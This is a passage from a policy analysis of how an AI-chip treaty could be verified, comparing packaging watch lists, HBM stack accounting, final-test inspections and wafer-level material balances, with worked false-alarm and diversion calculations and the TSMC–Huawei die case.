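Memory was probably a tighter limit on AI chips than packaging by late 2026, though packaging capacity may have been short as well. Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 that identified packaging capacity as the main constraint, but he quotes no production figures from it, and Reuters' account of the memory shortage is more specific and more recent.

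Chinese packagers have shown that they can do advanced packaging, but not that they can do it without foreign machines, so calling the problem solved is too strong. Huawei's 910C uses silicon interposers. The US government left most joining equipment out of its export controls, so Chinese packagers did not have to replace it, and Chinese foundries were still asking Hanmi for bonders in 2026.

The evidence therefore better supports the view that both steps still depend on imported equipment. The support is strong for memory, where CXMT's foreign suppliers are known, but for joining it comes mostly from Hanmi's sales and the large share of foreign tools in Chinese factories generally. Production figures from a line using only Chinese bonders and etchers would be a reason to change this judgement.

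CXMT, which had experienced staff, ample money and foreign tools, began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and expected limited production at the end of 2026. XMC has spent nearly three years on its line without confirmed output. A secret programme with fewer of these advantages would probably take longer and start with worse yields. But if it wanted only a thousand accelerators, it could discard four out of five stacks and still make enough.

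## Extending the packaging watch list to cover the substitutes

A register of TC bonders and silicon interposer lines would miss several ways of making an accelerator. The table compares the substitutes with the reference route, assuming that a state using HBM has to make its own.

| Route | Tracked tools removed | Tracked tools kept | New scarce inputs | Performance loss | Yield loss | Readiness in 2026 |
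|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-MUF as SK hynix uses it | None | TC bonders, interposer lines | Molding compound for narrow gaps | None apparent | None apparent for an experienced maker | Volume production |
| Short HBM stacks on flip-chip bonders | TC bonders | Interposer lines | Experience with thin dies | One-third to two-thirds of memory capacity | Unknown | No public test |
| RDL interposer | Interposer lines | TC bonders | Fine-line lithography, design skill | Small with HBM3 or HBM3E | Unpublished | Volume production |
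| Bridges molded into an interposer | Interposer lines, as now defined | TC bonders | Bridge dies, precise placement | None apparent | Unpublished | Volume production |
| Bridges in the substrate | Interposer lines, as now defined | TC bonders | Large substrates with cavities | Probably small | About 10% of packages; initially half of substrates | EMIB in volume, EMIB-T in first production |
| Glass interposer | Interposer lines | TC bonders | Packaging glass, laser machines | Unmeasured | Unpublished | Pilot lines |
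| Wafer-scale chip | Both | None | Specialised design, power and cooling module | Little memory; 1.3–2.6 times as many logic wafers | Small, because of spare cores | One company selling |
| DRAM bonded to the processor | Both | None | Hybrid bonders | Slower training because of heat | Large when bonding whole wafers | Proposed designs |
| One processor with GDDR | Both | None | None | About half an H100 for training | None apparent | Volume production |

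The last three routes need neither tracked tool, and nor would a combination of short HBM stacks with an RDL interposer or silicon bridges.

### Adding tools that several routes share

Inspectors could close some of the gaps by dropping the minimum area from the interposer entry, defining TC bonders by what they can do, and adding hybrid bonders. To close more of them, they would have to list machines that are more common. The last two columns below are judgements, since nobody publishes a full list of buyers.

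| Tool | Routes it could catch | Who else buys it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSV etcher | New HBM by any method, multilayer bonded DRAM, bridges with TSVs | Makers of camera sensors, motion sensors and radio chips | Moderate |
| Grinder for very thin wafers | New HBM, bonded DRAM | Makers of flash memory and power chips | High |
| Wafer molding press | MR-MUF, RDL interposers, molded bridges | Fan-out packagers of phone chips | High |
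| Fine-line RDL lithography | RDL interposers, molded bridges, glass interposers | Fan-out, display and substrate plants | High |
| Accurate die placer | Most routes except wafer-scale chips and whole-wafer bonding | Packagers of phone, PC and car chips | Very high |

TSV etchers are the most useful addition, because every HBM stack needs TSVs however its maker joins the dies. Registering them would cover the short stacks that a register of TC bonders misses. Copper-plating machines are less selective, because plants without TSVs also plate copper. In *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era*, An and Zhao (2026) describe one from their employer, Applied Materials, that forms microbumps as well as filling TSVs.

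A treaty definition of an advanced TSV etcher should leave out the speed criterion in the US definition, even though it would then cover more machines that make sensors and radio chips. Speed matters to a company making millions of stacks but not to a small programme. The newcomer in the worked example needed 248,000 DRAM dies, which would fit on about 410 wafers. At 1 micrometre a minute, a seventh of the speed in the US rule, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes 50 minutes to etch. One machine handling one wafer at a time could finish all 410 in about two weeks.

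Thresholds cause similar trouble for other tools. According to An and Zhao, an HBM die is roughly 1/25 as thick as a conventional DRAM die. Listing only grinders that can go that thin would miss short stacks, which have room for thicker dies and are the main route inspectors want to detect by monitoring grinders. Listing only lithography machines that can print 2/2 wiring would exclude many older fan-out plants from monitoring, but it would also miss a plant that used 5/5 wiring and more layers.

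Die placers are the hardest to list because there are thousands of them worldwide, but some newer models have a narrower purpose. *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5* (Wang, 2026) reports that Hanmi has launched a flip-chip bonder for AI chips and is offering it to foundries and OSATs. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company showed five machines in October for packages with dies side by side on an interposer. Makers could report sales of these models without reporting every die placer they sell. Such reports would help with monitoring large packages, but not a single processor that fits in an ordinary machine.

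Inspectors would also have to review their definitions as products change. ZDNet Korea reports that the standards body JEDEC is considering raising the height limit for HBM from about 775 to 900 micrometres. Some in the industry think this could delay hybrid bonding in HBM by five years, which would keep TC bonders relevant for longer. But the extra height could allow each die in a 12-layer stack to be about 10 micrometres thicker, so ordinary flip-chip bonders might manage taller stacks than they can now.

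Sales records would not cover machines that a state bought early or made itself. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* reports that the average price of lithography systems imported to China rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the average price of comparable ASML systems worldwide rose by about 20 percent. Rhodium attributes most of the difference to Chinese fabs buying more advanced models, often to stockpile them. Over roughly the same period, sales by China's five largest listed makers of chip-factory equipment grew at an annual rate of at least 30 percent in every quarter. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of installed machines and access to domestic toolmakers, as well as foreign suppliers' records.

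### Tracking materials and parts

Finished HBM stacks are the best part to track. Besides accelerators, only a few products use them, such as specialised networking and programmable chips, so false alarms should be rare. Tracking would detect stacks diverted from a declared maker to any packaging route that uses separate stacks, but not stacks made in a secret plant.

The US stack count tolerates a discrepancy of up to 1 percent, which would be too loose for a treaty. A site that packages 125,000 eight-stack accelerators a year uses a million stacks, so it could lose 10,000 of them, enough for 1,250 accelerators, and stay within the limit. Inspectors at large sites would need a fixed limit on missing stacks as well as a percentage.

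They would also have to track HBM stacks after packaging, since buyers in China reportedly removed HBM from very simple chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bars owners from salvaging parts from them without permission. Extending this rule to every package with HBM would, in theory, close the gap.

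Monitoring purchases of large package substrates would detect most interposer and bridge packages, whatever joins the memory. Makers of server processors and network switches also buy these substrates, so flagging purchases by substrate size alone would cause many false alarms. A purchase by a new customer that makes neither product would be more informative. This check would miss wafer-scale chips, which need no package substrate, and probably many GDDR designs, which can use smaller ones.

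Build-up film, the insulating film between a substrate's copper layers, is a poor candidate for the watch list. A thousand packages the size of TSMC's bridge test vehicle, each with 20 layers of film, would need only about 106 square metres of it, not counting waste. PC and server processors use the same material, so an order that size would not stand out. Suppliers' reports on molding compound for narrow gaps or glass for drilled substrates would cause fewer false alarms, but each would cover only one or two routes.

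### Inspecting OSATs and final test

A maker has to power up each finished accelerator to test whether it works. Inspectors can then see how large the package is, how much power it draws and whether it contains HBM, so they don't need to know which packaging route produced it.

The US government already relies on packagers for similar information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required companies to presume that many advanced processors were restricted AI chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an approved OSAT could rebut the presumption by attesting that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit would rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

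This test would catch several substitutes. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the processor in the RTX PRO 6000 has 92 billion. But Apple's M3 Max laptop processor also has 92 billion, as does the RTX 5090, the gaming counterpart of the RTX PRO 6000. Groq's first accelerator, with about 27 billion transistors and no HBM, would be treated as an ordinary chip. A treaty would need a lower limit to include it, and that limit would also cover more ordinary processors.

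According to TrendForce, ordinary Taiwanese chip designers have already complained that such checks raised their costs because they had to give foundries more information about their products. The companies, most of which sell to module makers or to companies that build finished electronics, also found parts of the enforcement unclear.

The government has since made attestations less important. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective 19 November gives fabs and OSATs fewer ways to rebut the presumption. They also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer. Companies in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify for authorisation and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives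 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, so the details may change.

Treaty inspectors could check packages directly. Scher and colleagues point to a 1987 arms treaty under which inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a missile factory and X-ray some of them. An X-ray of a chip package could show large dies and memory stacks but not what the processor can do, so inspectors would also need test records and a sample of working packages.

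For accelerators that use GDDR or LPDDR memory, monitoring would have to continue to the board factory, because a test of the processor's package cannot show whether the card will have 32 gigabytes of memory, like the RTX 5090, or 96, like the RTX PRO 6000.

Inspecting only OSATs would miss many plants. SEMI counted 500 OSAT sites among 670 assembly and test facilities in a 2024 press release carried by Semiconductor Packaging News. If the same share holds for today's 820 sites, about 200 of them belong to chipmakers. Intel packages many of its own processors, and Cerebras finishes its wafers at its own plant.

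Gerber's *US-JOINT Consortium* lists the ten largest OSATs, of which six have their headquarters in Taiwan and two in China. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore also depend heavily on Taiwan's cooperation.

Counting test machines would reveal little, because one machine could test 1,000 accelerators in a week if each took ten minutes. Inspectors would need to be on site or have access to the site's records. They should also treat connected buildings as one site, since Rhodium reports that Chinese companies have linked older fabs to advanced ones with "wafer bridges". Even then, final-test inspections would catch secret production only at plants inspectors already know about.

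### How many alarms would be false

Suppose 1,000 sites own a listed tool, and 20 of them, or 2 percent, package accelerators. A check flags 90 percent of those 20 sites, which is 18, and 10 percent of the other 980, which is 98. Only 18 of the 116 flagged sites, or about 16 percent, actually package accelerators.

In general, the share of flagged sites that are true finds is

*p·t* / (*p·t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*),

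where *p* is the share of sites that package accelerators, *t* is the share of those sites that the check flags, and *f* is the share of other sites that it flags. The same check performs very differently on different lists:

| Sites on the list that package accelerators | Flagged sites that are true finds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 2% |

A list of silicon interposer lines might fall near the top of this table, and a list of plants with flip-chip machines near the bottom. Adding a common machine to the watch list therefore makes every alarm less informative, even if the check does not change.

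These figures include sites that package accelerators openly. Suppose 16 of the 820 plants on SEMI's list package them under monitoring and one other does so in secret. The check would probably flag the secret plant, but it would also flag about 80 plants that don't package accelerators, so only about 1 percent of the alarms outside the monitored plants would be true.

Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a well-funded inspectorate could probably visit 80 packaging plants. Fully auditing each plant's production would be much harder. The IAEA also publishes guidelines for building facilities that are easy to inspect. Packagers could similarly keep large processors on separate lines, so that inspectors wouldn't have to examine everything else.

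### Whether overlapping routes make a longer list work

A state that avoids one listed item may still need several others. For example, combining short HBM stacks with an RDL interposer would avoid both current entries but still require TSV etchers, fine-line lithography, die placers, substrates and final testing. Inspectors who missed any one of these might still notice a suspicious combination of the others.

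Suppose they again start with 1,000 sites, of which 20 package accelerators, and run five independent checks. Each check flags 60 percent of accelerator sites and 10 percent of other sites.

| Rule for visiting a site | Accelerator sites flagged | Other sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 20 | 401 |
| At least three flags | 14 | 8 |

Requiring three flags before a visit misses six of the 20 sites, but about 62 percent of visits would find accelerator packaging. A longer list can therefore be useful if inspectors act on combinations of items rather than on any single item.

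This calculation treats the checks as independent, but they are not fully independent. A large fan-out plant may use fine lithography, molding presses, die placers and large substrates to make phone and network chips, so it would set off several checks at once, while a secret line equipped by a state's own toolmakers might set off none. Both problems would make the results worse than those in the table.

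The list could also keep growing until it covered most of the electronics industry. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests restricting access to inputs as basic as silicon wafers. US export rules offer a better model for common equipment. According to CSIS, they set country-wide limits on tools useful only for advanced chips, but use limits based on the user or purpose for tools that also make older chips. A treaty could similarly register TSV etchers, TC bonders and hybrid bonders everywhere, and use records of common machines only to investigate sites already under suspicion.

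This list, together with HBM accounting and inspections at final test, would close most of the gaps for accelerators that use HBM. It would help much less with a single processor that uses GDDR, because the machines and parts for that route are all widely sold for ordinary uses. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics processors out of their analysis, so their finding that chip tracking would work today does not cover this route. Negotiators would have to decide whether to track gaming processors before inspectors could know which packages to look for.

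## Whether to count wafers instead

Every accelerator uses processor dies, which a fab has to print on silicon wafers. Inspectors could therefore count wafers at the fabs, however companies later join the dies to memory. The count would include wafer-scale chips and processors that use GDDR memory, both of which packaging checks mostly miss.

There are also fewer fabs than packaging plants. SEMI lists more than 820 assembly and test facilities, while Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. A fab is much larger than a packaging line and needs far more specialised machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today. They expect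 this to remain true for some years unless dangerous AI comes to need much less computing.

The drawback of counting wafers is that most advanced wafers have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor dies. A store of HBM is therefore almost certainly connected to accelerators, while an advanced wafer is more likely to hold chips for phones or PCs.

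### What proposals say about fabs

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production but only three include inspections of fabs. The most detailed plan is in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, which distinguishes three ways to make chips in secret:

- **A declared fab makes more chips than it reports.** As well as monitoring purchases and gates, inspectors could fit instruments to the machines or their power supply.
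- **A declared fab has undeclared machines.** Inspectors could search for the machines and compare the building with its declared design to find hidden rooms.
- **The whole fab is undeclared.** Governments could look for it with satellites and suppliers' sales records, then ask for an inspection of the suspicious site.

Inspectors would need outside help to find an undeclared fab. The same paper reviews four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's usual procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of them. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

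*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of what each fab produces, with volumes, technical specifications and sales. An international body would also keep a register of the tools and components critical for making advanced chips.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how ready these measures are. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections, including cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which Scher co-wrote, rates them only medium, meaning they still need significant work. It gives its top rating to spotting new fab construction and confirming that a fab has shut down. Both are easier than confirming that a working fab has reported every wafer, which is one reason the paper considers a complete moratorium on new AI chips.

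The proposals for lithography machines concentrate on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) models, which leaves a gap much like the one in the packaging watch list. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that an older ASML machine, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre chips, and probably better ones if the owner accepts low output and yield. Huawei's Ascend accelerators use 7-nanometre dies, and export rules still allowed sales of the NXT:1980 to China. Inspectors would have to register these older machines too, although many make ordinary chips.

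They would also have to find machines that had already escaped export controls. In February 2026, the toolmaker Applied Materials settled with the US government for about $252 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The government alleged 56 violations involving about $126 million of actual or attempted shipments to SMIC and its subsidiaries. The company had sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea for further assembly and testing, then treated the finished machines as no longer American.

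New buyers can also appear quickly. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on fab equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. They think it now controls several fabs through related companies. A register that began with today's well-known chipmakers could easily miss some of these fabs.

### How many wafers 100,000 accelerators need

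At a 60 percent yield, a wafer supplies about 38 good dies of 800 square millimetres, as in the comparison with wafer-scale chips. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators with one die each need about 2,600 wafers. Packaging losses raise the number of wafers to about 2,740 if 95 percent of packages work, or 3,470 if 75 percent do.

The table applies the same assumptions to other designs. It counts one 800-square-millimetre die as roughly equal to an H100. For the smaller dies, it uses the defect density that gives the large die a 60 percent yield, so a die half the size has a 77 percent yield.

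| Design supplying 100,000 H100-equivalents | Wafers before packaging losses | At 95% packaging yield | At 75% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die per package | 2,600 | 2,740 | 3,470 |
| Two 400 mm² dies per package | 1,810 | 1,900 | 2,410 |
| 200,000 GDDR cards with 750 mm² dies | 4,830 | 5,090 | 6,440 |
| Wafer-scale chips worth 15–30 H100s each | 3,300–6,700 | 3,500–7,000 | 4,400–8,900 |

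Switching from a silicon interposer to an RDL interposer, bridges or glass changes only the packaging yield in this calculation. If that yield falls from 95 to 75 percent, the wafer count rises by about 27 percent. Inspectors could therefore make a useful estimate without knowing the packaging method.

Anyone counting wafers would need to know the processor design. Making 100,000 wafer-scale chips would take 100,000 wafers, nearly 40 times as many as making the same number of accelerators from ordinary dies. The difference is much smaller when measured by computing capacity. A wafer limit should therefore apply to computing capacity, with a separate estimate of output per wafer for each design.

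Splitting the processor into smaller dies reduces the number of wafers needed by about 30 percent, because each defect spoils less silicon. Huawei is already moving to smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400, probably to improve yield.

Die yield matters more than the packaging method. If the yield were 30 percent instead of 60, every number in the first row of the table would double. Patel and colleagues describe SMIC's yields on large 7-nanometre dies as poor but do not give a figure that would settle the question, so inspectors would have to measure yields at each fab.

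### Why so few wafers are hard to miss on paper and easy to miss in practice

These numbers are small for the industry. Epoch AI estimates that fabs worldwide made about 1.1 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, they make 3,470 wafers in about seven hours. A thousand accelerators would need only about 35 wafers, even with a 75 percent packaging yield.

The same is true of one large fab. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month starts 360,000 a year, and 3,470 wafers is about 1 percent of that. Suppose all its wafers carry 800-square-millimetre dies and 60 percent of the dies work. If the fab reported a yield of 59.4 percent, it could divert enough good dies for 100,000 accelerators and record them as scrap. Inspectors could not detect a false report that small by comparing the reported yield with other fabs' yields.

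A fab with fewer AI customers would have to distort its records more. If only 12 percent of its wafers carried AI dies, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the industry-wide share, it would have to report a yield of about 55 percent on those wafers. Inspectors could challenge that figure more easily, especially if they had measured the yield themselves.

China's production is smaller but still large enough for this to matter. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. With a 30 percent die yield and a 75 percent packaging yield, the dies for 100,000 accelerators would take about 6,900 wafers, or less than four days of SMIC's forecast 2026 capacity.

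Inspectors would also have to tell accelerator wafers from other wafers. Die size rules out phone chips, but some gaming and server processors have dies as large as an accelerator's, and an accelerator can use smaller dies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could check chips' built-in security features by examining the designs and testing randomly chosen chips, with strict precautions against leaks. The same access would let the experts identify accelerators.

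Screening every advanced chip can be disruptive, as the US rule of November 2026 shows. The rule covers many chips made at 16 nanometres or below. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, explains that a fab can no longer rely on the specifications its customer supplies. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a report that TSMC had paused shipments to both Chinese and other designers. A source it quotes says the rule affects chips for phones and self-driving cars. TSMC has not confirmed the pause, and nobody has published the number of shipments involved.

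### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The US government had a practical reason to stop fabs from trusting their customers. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei directly since September 2020, according to a forum post on SemiWiki that cites Reuters. Huawei still obtained a large stock of TSMC dies for its Ascend accelerators through Sophgo, a Chinese company that was a TSMC customer.

The two main estimates of how many Ascend dies TSMC made differ by almost half. US officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million and say the dies fit both the 910B and the 910C. Neither figure comes from a published TSMC record.

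About 80 dies of 665 square millimetres fit on a wafer. If 60 percent worked and the estimates count only good dies, TSMC processed between 42,000 and 60,000 wafers for this order, at least 12 times the 3,470 in the calculation above. The order went undetected despite its size because TSMC believed it was making chips for a legitimate customer.

TSMC knew how many wafers it had made, so a wafer count alone would not have revealed the problem. In 2024, TechInsights examined a finished Huawei product and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo and began an investigation. According to Tweakers' Dutch summary of Reuters reporting, the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and considered fining TSMC a billion dollars or more.

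In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's "die bank" to last up to nine more months, until about a year and a half after TSMC cut off the supply. They think Huawei would have made far fewer accelerators in 2024 and 2025 without the stockpiled dies.

Stored dies are a serious problem for any treaty that begins by counting new wafers. Silicon dies can last for years in dry storage and take up little space. Inspectors would therefore need records from before the treaty. For example, fabs could list every large order from the previous five years, and each customer would have to show where the dies went. Inspectors would then know which customers could not account for their purchases, though not where any hidden dies were.

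### A material balance from wafer to accelerator

A material balance could connect these records by matching what each production stage receives against what it passes on, scraps and keeps in stock. The table shows a simplified balance for 1,000 wafers, with no opening stock. It assumes that 98 percent of wafers survive processing, 60 percent of dies work and 95 percent of packages pass the final test.

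| Stage | Received | Passed on | Scrapped | Still in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 1,000 wafers | 980 wafers | 20 wafers | 0 |
| Die testing | 62,720 dies | 37,632 dies | 25,088 dies | 0 |
| Packaging | 37,632 dies | 35,150 packages | 1,850 packages | 632 dies |

Now suppose the fab reports a die yield of 58 percent. It declares 36,378 good dies, sends that number to the packager, and diverts the other 1,254. The packager's records would agree with the fab's. But the fab would also claim to have scrapped 26,342 dies, and only 25,088 would be in the scrap. To catch the difference, inspectors would have to make fabs keep their scrap until someone had checked it.

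They would not have to examine every scrapped die. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* gives a formula for random checks. If *M* of *N* declared items are missing or fake, the number that inspectors must examine to have a probability *p* of finding at least one is about

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

A fab that processed 360,000 wafers of large dies a year at a 60 percent yield would scrap about 9.2 million dies. Diverting enough dies for 100,000 accelerators, at a 75 percent packaging yield, would add 133,000 false entries to the scrap record, with no scrapped dies to match them. Inspectors could have a 90 percent chance of finding a false entry by checking about 160 entries at random. If the fab diverted only enough for 1,000 accelerators, they would have to check about 16,000 entries for the same chance. If they could limit the search to the 12 percent of wafers with AI dies, they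 would need only about 20 checks for 100,000 accelerators and 1,900 for 1,000.

A wafer balance is therefore quite a good check against a diversion of 100,000 accelerators but a poor one against a diversion of 1,000. The check also depends on inspectors being able to tell a genuine reject from a blank or another product's reject. A fab already records where each die sat on its wafer and whether it passed its tests, so inspectors could compare the scrap with those records.

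Timing is another difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that fabs produce the dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerators ship, so the balance for each batch would stay open that long. Nuclear inspectors can ask a plant to stop work while they take an inventory, which may take ten people one or two weeks at a large site. Stopping a busy fab would be far more expensive, so inspectors would probably rely on instruments and a running count.

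The nuclear record is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full safeguards. Accounting may have deterred some states, though others may have preferred secret sites.

Packaging records are most useful when the fab's count is correct but its customer is lying. In Sophgo's case, inspectors following a material balance would have asked which packager received the dies and what products came out. More than 2 million dies without matching packages would have been hard to explain. The check also works in reverse. A packager that ships more accelerators than its declared supply of dies allows must have another source, such as old stock or a secret fab.

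The records would be more convincing if they came from separate companies. TSMC makes most advanced dies and also packages many of them, so a false number could appear in both sets of records. A government could also order a domestic fab and packager to report the same false figures. Memory makers offer a partial check, because each accelerator model has a fixed number of HBM stacks. A packager that reports 10,000 eight-stack accelerators must account for at least 80,000 stacks, and foreign suppliers may have sold it some of them.

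### Wafers alone, packaging alone, or both

The next table compares three monitoring designs, assuming that packaging inspectors have the longer watch list and can visit final-test sites.

| What the state does | Wafers alone | Packaging alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports good dies as scrap | Would probably find 100,000 accelerators' worth, but not 1,000 | Works only if the dies need tracked tools, declared HBM or an inspected plant | Adds a second chance to find them |
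| Orders accelerator dies under a false description | Works if inspectors check the design | Works if the dies reach an inspected plant | Would probably show dies without matching packages |
| Uses dies stored before the treaty | Misses them | Works if they need tracked tools, declared HBM or an inspected plant | Also gives inspectors past orders to investigate |
| Makes processors for GDDR cards | Counts the processors | Mostly misses them | Can follow them to the board factory |
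| Makes wafer-scale chips | Counts the wafers | Misses them | Counts the wafers |
| Builds a secret fab | Depends on equipment records and intelligence | May find the packaging line | Gives inspectors two places to look |

Packaging checks would matter most in a treaty's first years, when states might still have large stores of dies. As those dies ran out or became obsolete, new production would matter more and wafer counts would become more useful. An agreement meant to last for decades should therefore start counting at the fab, even though wafer counts alone would be a weak check at first.

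Using both would also make packaging inspections more manageable, because inspectors would not have to treat all 820 assembly and test facilities alike. They could follow large dies from declared fabs to the plants that package them, and keep unannounced visits for plants with suspicious combinations of equipment. The burden would still be considerable, because inspectors would need access to the designs of ordinary phone and server chips. Companies would resist this, and the shipments that TSMC reportedly held back suggest that even a paper check can cause delays.

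### Whether DRAM wafers deserve equal weight

At reported yields, memory takes roughly three to ten times as many wafers as processors do. An H100-like accelerator with five 8-layer HBM stacks needs 40 memory dies, not counting the base dies. About 600 such dies fit on a wafer, so 100,000 accelerators would need about 6,700 DRAM wafers if nothing failed. They would need about 9,500 at SK hynix's reported 70 percent yield for stacks, and between 22,000 and 33,000 at CXMT's reported 20–30 percent.

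The larger number does not make DRAM easier to monitor. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15 percent of world production. That implies about 1.75 million DRAM wafers a month worldwide, a rate at which factories would produce the 9,500 in about four hours. Nearly all of those wafers go into ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers. A DRAM count would also leave out wafer-scale chips and processors such as Groq's, which use no DRAM of their own.

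Inspectors would do better to start counting when a DRAM wafer receives TSVs. Most ordinary DRAM does not need them, so a wafer with TSVs is much more likely to end up in an HBM stack. Patel and colleagues consider TSV equipment critical for HBM. They think restrictions on advanced TC bonders matter less, because a memory maker can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost.

Memory may currently limit China's accelerator production more than processors do. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC and other sources could supply dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Even that lower figure was probably too high, since no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by November 2026. An inspector who counted only processor wafers would greatly overestimate how many HBM accelerators China could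 make.

How long this remains true depends partly on whether other memory is good enough. Patel and colleagues say that GDDR and LPDDR are unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for running models at large scale. That may be right for companies competing at the frontier. But by the earlier estimate, 2,000 GDDR cards could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about a month, so a violator might not need HBM.

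Processor wafers should come first in the accounts because every route uses them. HBM wafers with TSVs deserve nearly as much attention while most accelerators use HBM and hidden stocks of it are limited. Ordinary DRAM wafers deserve much less, and inspectors could only spot-check them at the fabs that also make HBM.
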